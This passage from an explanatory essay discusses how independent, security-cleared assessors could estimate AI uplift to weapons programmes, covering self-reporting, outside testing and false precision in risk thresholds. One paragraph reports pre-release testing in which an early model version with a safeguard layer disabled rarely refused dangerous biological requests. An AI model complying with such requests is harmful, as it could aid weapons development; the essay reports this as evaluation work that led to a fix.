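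Unlike teams in a weapons programme, the sensor project's teams could buy parts openly, ask suppliers for advice and work without fear of arrest. The experiment would therefore measure how far copies can replace specialists under good conditions. An assessor would have to adjust the result for secrecy and for steps in a weapons programme that have no harmless equivalent.

### Assessors who can see the secrets

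Outsiders know least about the most important inputs. Governments often classify records of how long each stage of a past programme took, which specialists it lacked and how many designs failed. OpenAI has set capability levels for biology but not for nuclear weapons. If a model showed dangerous nuclear ability, the company would consult the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". An assessor with a security clearance could put real values into the seven steps and publish only the range of results.

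Companies now do most of this assessment themselves. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times, but The Next Web reports that it had not done so for the August report.

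Outside testers have already found problems that a developer then fixed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including one without biological safeguards. In one test described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

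SecureBio had 18 days between first getting access to a model and delivering its final report. That is enough time to run prepared tests, but not an experiment with hundreds of people. Assessors could run slow experiments once or twice a year and use short tests to judge whether each new model had changed the result much.

OpenAI has also started to let assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Estimating the uplift to a weapons programme is a different job, but the same arrangements could support it.

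Assessors need to be independent as well as security-cleared. The US government tests models for weapons risks and also runs them in its own weapons laboratory, so its officials may have reasons to keep some findings quiet, and other governments may not accept their word. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers would be a good starting point. Under those rules, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and they can publish disagreements if they leave out confidential details. A panel could combine cleared scientists who meet these conditions with people who know how models perform in large teams. It would publish its method and its estimated range, but keep secret any inputs that might show a hostile programme which of its weaknesses AI could fix.

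### The charge of false precision

A sceptic could object that the exercise makes guesses look like measurements. The invented programme's four years follow from the assumption that desk work fills two years out of five, just as Allison and Herzog's results follow from their assumed growth rates. Officials may remember the single figure and forget the range. A company that wants to release a model could adjust the inputs until the answer falls just below its threshold.

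A threshold stated in words does not avoid these dangers, because anyone who decides whether help is "significant" is still judging an amount without writing it down. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The companies have since revised several of these policies, but the CB-2 threshold still has no published cutoff score.

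Written numbers make disagreements easier to settle. If one specialist thinks AI will shorten a programme by three years and another thinks it will save a few months, comparing their estimates at each of the seven steps can show whether they disagree about the model's ability or about how long testing takes. Numbers fixed in advance also make it obvious when a company changes its standard. The sensor experiment could prove an estimate wrong, and assessors who predicted its results badly would have reason to widen their ranges for weapons.

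An estimate should be only as precise as the evidence allows. For the invented programme, "roughly 15 to 50 specialist-years, and probably no more than two years off the schedule" is a fairer summary than "43.2 specialist-years and four years off the schedule". Some inputs, such as the chance that a government decides to start a programme, have so little evidence that an assessor should show the result for several assumed values rather than build a single estimate into the calculation.
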